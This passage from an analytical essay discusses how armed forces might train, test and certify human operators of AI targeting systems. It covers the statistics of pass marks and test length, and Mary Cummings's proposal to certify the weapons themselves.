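Airlines come closest to a full programme of this kind. Pilots return regularly to a simulator, where instructors make engines and instruments fail, and they need separate training for different types of aircraft. Before the 737 MAX could fly passengers again, American regulators required its pilots to practise in a simulator, including on the faults behind the two crashes. Boeing had promoted the aircraft partly by saying that pilots of earlier 737s could switch to it without simulator training. Airlines wanted to save that time, and armed forces that buy AI under pressure have a similar incentive to cut training.

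Military AI education has tended to be more general. The Pentagon's 2020 *AI Education Strategy* sorted personnel into six groups by what they do with AI, from those who lead AI policy to those who "employ" it. Sorting people by task is a good start, but Horowitz and Kahn's findings are a reason for caution about short general courses.

Other schemes concentrate knowledge in a few officers. In December 2025 the US Army announced a career field, 49B, for officers who specialise in AI and machine learning. They receive graduate-level training and practical experience in building, deploying and maintaining AI systems. Such an officer could read the engineer's test report, find the passage about low camera angles and explain it to the unit.

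Britain's Responsible AI Senior Officers answer for how a large organisation develops and uses AI. They can insist on a training plan, delay a risky project or make someone produce a warning, but they don't sit beside operators. A specialist in the unit can pass the warning on. Neither replaces a trained operator, because only the operator sees the picture in the 40 seconds before a strike.

### What a score of 27 out of 30 means

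If an examiner plants 30 wrong recommendations in a test and an operator catches 27, the operator scores 90 per cent. That score is only a rough measure of the operator, because luck plays a large part in a test with so few wrong recommendations.

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 73 to 98 per cent. An operator who catches 73 per cent of such errors in the long run would score 27 or better in about one test in 40, and one who catches 98 per cent would score 27 or worse about as rarely, so the result is reasonably compatible with any long-run rate between the two. If the software later makes 100 wrong recommendations, this operator might let through anywhere from 2 to 27 of them.

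A pass mark of 27 out of 30 would therefore pass many weaker operators and fail many good ones. Operators who truly catch 80 per cent of errors would have about a one-in-eight chance of passing, or about one in three if allowed three attempts with fresh cases each time. Those who catch 90 per cent would fail more than a third of the time. Raising the pass mark to 30 would keep out nearly all the weaker operators, but it would also fail four out of five operators who catch 95 per cent.

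Only a longer test reduces both kinds of mistake. The examiner has to hide the errors among correct recommendations, so the length grows quickly. If one recommendation in ten is wrong and each takes two minutes, the cost for one operator is:

| Errors planted | Errors caught | 95% confidence interval | Recommendations to review | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27 | 73% to 98% | 300 | 10 hours |
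| 120 | 108 | 83% to 95% | 1,200 | 40 hours |
| 300 | 270 | 86% to 93% | 3,000 | 100 hours |

Testing 1,000 operators would take nearly 6 person-years with the shortest test and about 57 with the longest, at 220 eight-hour days a year. Some of the longest test would have to be repeated after a major update.

Examiners must also count how many correct recommendations the operator rejects, because an operator who rejects everything would catch all 30 errors. The 10-hour test includes 270 correct recommendations, enough to estimate the rate of wrongful rejections fairly well without further testing.

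Making errors as rare as they are in real use would make the test more realistic but much longer. With one error in every hundred recommendations, planting 30 errors takes 3,000 recommendations and 100 hours. With one in ten, the test takes 10 hours but probably overstates how well the operator would catch errors in real use, as the research on rare objects suggests. An examiner who uses the shorter test should treat 90 per cent as an optimistic figure.

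A unit could use the time better by planting six errors among 60 recommendations in a weekly two-hour session. After a year, the operator would have faced about 300 planted errors and had regular practice. The early results may be out of date because the operator has improved or the unit has replaced the software, but a supervisor would still know much more than after a single exam.

An armed force can also judge the course with a shorter test than it would need to judge each operator. If 100 operators take the 30-error test, their average score is accurate to within about two percentage points, even if their skill varies considerably. That is enough to tell whether a new course is better than the old one, but not which of the 100 should be kept from operating the weapon. A certificate based on a short test should therefore mean only that the holder completed a course that works on average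 and did not do very badly on the test.

### Certifying the weapon instead

Mary Cummings, a former Navy aviator, would put much less weight on the operator. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she proposes replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". People misidentify targets under stress, so having a person at the controls does not guarantee a better decision. Cummings would have people certify, before a weapon enters service, that it does better than humans at the same task. She calls many targeting algorithms brittle and doubts that image recognition is good enough to meet this standard for targets that move or appear unexpectedly.

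Machines are easier to test statistically than people. A computer can run a detector on 10,000 pictures in the time an operator takes to check the first few, and every copy of the same software will give the same answers. If a detector makes no mistakes on about 300 randomly chosen pictures, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on pictures of that kind is below 1 per cent. Testers could not establish anything so precise about each of thousands of soldiers, who also get tired and forget.

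Certification makes the most sense where operators have no time to contribute, such as when several missiles arrive at once. Testers could have fed the flight paths of friendly aircraft into the Patriot's software before the war and counted how many it labelled as missiles.

However, a certificate is useful only to the extent that the test conditions match the conditions of use. The detector in the valley had passed trials with high-flying drones, and a certificate based on those trials would have been correct but useless under low cloud. Someone has to notice when the conditions no longer match, and often only the operator can, so the operator still needs to know what the tests covered.

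Many weapons also depend on the operator to catch their mistakes, as the 737 MAX depended on its pilots. Testers therefore need to certify these weapons together with typical operators, under the time pressure and frequency of errors those operators will face. This takes more work than testing software alone, but less than measuring every operator precisely, because testers can pool the results from a sample of crews.

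Cummings's standard still requires testing people, since a weapon can be shown to do "better than humans" only if somebody has measured how well humans do. The result depends on which humans are tested. A weapon that wrongly attacks 8 per cent of the civilian vehicles it meets does better than badly trained crews who attack 12 per cent, but worse than well-trained crews who attack 4 per cent. A force that trains its operators poorly would therefore find it easier to certify the machines that replace them.
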